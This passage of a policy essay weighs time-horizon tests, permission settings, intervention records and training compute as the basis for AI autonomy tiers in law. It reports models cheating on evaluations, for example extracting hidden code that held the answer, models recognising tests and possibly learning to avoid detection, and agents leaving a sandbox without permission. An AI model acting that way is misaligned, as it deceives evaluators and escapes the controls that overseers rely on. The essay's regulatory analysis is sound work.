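*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / 289)^0.585).

| Success rate in the law | Time horizon | In the strict tier? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | Yes |
| 70% | about 68 minutes | Yes |
| 75% | about 44 minutes | No |
| 80% | 27 minutes | No |

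The right success rate depends on what the tier is for. A 50% rate is already high if legislators are worried about break-ins, because an agent that fails can often try again. But even 80% is too low for deciding whether a firm can safely leave an agent unsupervised, since the agent could fail one task in five. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

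The law could specify a 50% success rate. Opus 4.5 would then clearly exceed the one-hour threshold, because even the bottom of METR's confidence interval was 1 hour 50 minutes. But if a threshold were close to a model's estimated horizon, the model's classification could still change with the test. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection of tasks in January, its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. That would have moved the model across a five-hour threshold, though the model had not changed. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes.

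The larger collection made the estimates more precise, but the new interval for Opus 4.5 still ran from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer and used estimates for the others.

### When the model cheats

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

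| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Its standard method is to count cheating as failure, which is reasonable for researchers who want to know what a model can do within the rules. In a law, however, a model could get a lower score, and so a lighter tier, by cheating more. But a regulator should surely look more closely at an agent that breaks the rules of a test.

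METR also has too few hard tasks. The Decoder reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. So the measure is least precise for the most capable models, which the strictest tier would cover.

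*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest evaluations on 20 November. They include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks should help with measurement at the top of the scale. The open-ended tasks make a single score harder to defend, because models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

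A fixed threshold would also become outdated quickly. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that is right, it would roughly quadruple in the nearly eight months the EU took to pass the Digital Omnibus, which was fast for legislation.

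### Autonomy at work

Developers have begun to publish data from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding on their own 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time when writing code for the software that runs finished models.

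In an earlier set of OpenAI figures, from January to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

This measure is closer to what a law on autonomy would need, but people intervene less both when an agent works well and when they have stopped paying attention. If the manager never opens the office agent's reports, the agent's records will show no interventions, so a regulator would also need to know whether anyone was monitoring it.

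A model's tier can also depend on whether it is measured by tests or by results from real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. (The second figure is adjusted upward for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools.) Estimates based on METR's tests are about six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. If the threshold were one hour at 80% success, leading models would be in the strict tier according to the tests but outside it according to the companies' records.

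Part of the gap comes from METR's timings, which rely on testers with little background in each task. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. That still leaves a sizeable gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met its standard for an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's capability index.

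The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Gardhouse and colleagues cite, documents the technical and safety features of agents already in use. A regulator could use this public catalogue to compare products, for instance by identifying which agents ask for approval before a payment, but a list of features can't show how many customers have turned that step off.

### Settings that the customer controls

The customer's settings are a problem for any measure that a vendor applies before sale. Suppose 900 of the office agent's customers approve every order, while another 100 let it place 40 orders between reviews. The average is

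(900 × 1 + 100 × 40) / 1,000 = 4.9 orders per review.

No customer lets the agent place the average number of orders between reviews. A tier for agents that place more than ten orders between reviews would exclude the product based on that average, even though 100 firms let it place 40.

The agent's time horizon wouldn't distinguish these customers either. They all have the same model and tools, and METR's test doesn't account for who approves the orders. Adding tools might change the horizon, but a vendor can't run a new test for every combination a customer might choose.

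Even the software METR uses to run its tests seems to affect its estimates a little. When METR replaced that software but kept the tasks the same, o3's estimate fell from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Much of this could be noise, since all the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals. But METR found that o3 and GPT-4o had significantly higher success rates with the old software.

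A vendor could instead report the greatest autonomy that the product's settings allow, and each customer could keep a record of its own settings, both of which an inspector can check.

### Models that recognise a test

Cohen and colleagues argue that nobody can safely test the most capable planning agents. Ordinary evaluations already face a milder version of this problem. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's safety document for the later GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model recognises tests than GPT-6 Astra showed.

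This makes a low score weaker evidence than a high one, though it doesn't show that either model scored low on purpose. A model that completes a ten-hour task without cheating has shown that it can do it, but a model that fails might lack the ability, might have had poor tools or might not have tried. A regulator could therefore treat a high score as a reason to put a model in a stricter tier, but shouldn't leave one out because of a low score alone.

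METR adds that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved less in tests, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out whether this had happened, and companies currently set the terms of that access. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

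The AI Office's legal power to demand information would help, but running the tests takes time. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks per model for its time-horizon evaluations, and it skips some releases. Testing at that pace might be manageable for a handful of leading models each year, but not for every office agent on the market.

### Staying just below the line

Providers can also find ways to stay under a legal threshold. If the law limited the number of steps an agent may take without approval, as Osogami suggests, a provider could combine ten purchases into one command and count it as a single step. If it limited the time between approvals to an hour, the agent could ask the user to click "approve" every 59 minutes. A provider that had to stay below a certain time horizon could lower the agent's measured result by testing it with poor tools.

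Legislators should want some of the redesigns that providers make to get below a threshold, such as adding a cap on spending. A good threshold is hard to get below without reducing the danger. Limits on permissions meet this standard fairly well, but they need careful drafting. A €1,000 limit on each order achieves little if the agent can split a €10,000 purchase into ten orders, so the law should also limit total spending over a week or a month.

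### Training compute

The AI Act already uses training compute as a numerical proxy, presuming that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk. A developer can estimate this number before training starts. It doesn't change when a customer connects another tool, and the model's behavior in a test can't lower it.

A regulator still has to trust or verify the developer's records for this number. The choice of threshold is also fairly arbitrary, and some researchers have recommended 10²⁶ operations, ten times the Act's figure. Osogami cites Hooker's argument that such thresholds should change as data, training methods and model designs improve, and that regulators should also test models against specific risks.

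The main drawback is that training compute gives little information about agents. The office agent that buys supplies unattended could run on the same model as the one that only reports prices, so their training compute would be identical. Training compute also does not capture abilities that come from computation while the agent works. Osogami, who makes this objection, concedes that nobody yet has a better way to evaluate existential risks.

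### Which measures could serve now

A supporter of autonomy tiers can reply that the law routinely uses rough proxies. A speed limit identifies dangerous driving only crudely, because a careful driver at 55 km/h may be safer than a distracted one at 45. British law draws a fairly simple line between cars that drive themselves and cars that don't. Interface points out that manufacturers must also share operating data, which gives courts and insurers evidence for working out who was at fault.

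This reply is right about proxies, but a speed limit works partly because two cameras will give nearly the same reading for the same car. Training compute is also fairly repeatable, though only loosely related to danger. Time horizons give a regulator more information about what a model can do, but the top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 13 times the bottom. A legislator can more easily accept a measure that is loosely related to harm than one whose results change when someone revises the test.

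How precise the test needs to be also depends on the legal consequences of a high score. A mistake matters little if the developer only has to answer more questions, but one that stops the developer from selling the model could be very expensive and would give the developer good grounds to challenge the test in court.

Regulators could therefore use time horizons as evidence now, without setting a fixed threshold. METR had no reliable horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still concluded from other test scores and the general trend that the model's software and research abilities weren't far beyond its rivals'. The Commission can make a similar judgement when it decides whether to designate a model as a systemic risk, since the Act lets it weigh autonomy alongside other criteria.

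| Measure | What it could do now | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions and approval settings | Decide which agents bring extra duties for vendors and customers | Show how capable the underlying model is |
| Training compute | Decide which developers must test their models and report to regulators | Distinguish two agents that run on the same model |
| Time horizon | Help the Commission decide whether to designate a model | Provide a fixed boundary between tiers |
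| Records of human intervention | Help inspectors check oversight after sale | Classify a product before anyone has used it |

For a product like the office agent, permissions are the most practical basis for a tier. The vendor can state what the agent can do without approval and how much it can spend. A regulator can check this by telling a test copy to place an order above the limit. If the payment software enforces the limit, it will refuse the order whether or not the model recognises the test.

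This measures only the autonomy that people have given an agent. In July, OpenAI's agents left their sandbox without permission. An agent that can get around its limits would look safe on a list of permissions, so for the most capable models a regulator also needs evidence of what the model can do when controls are in place to stop it.
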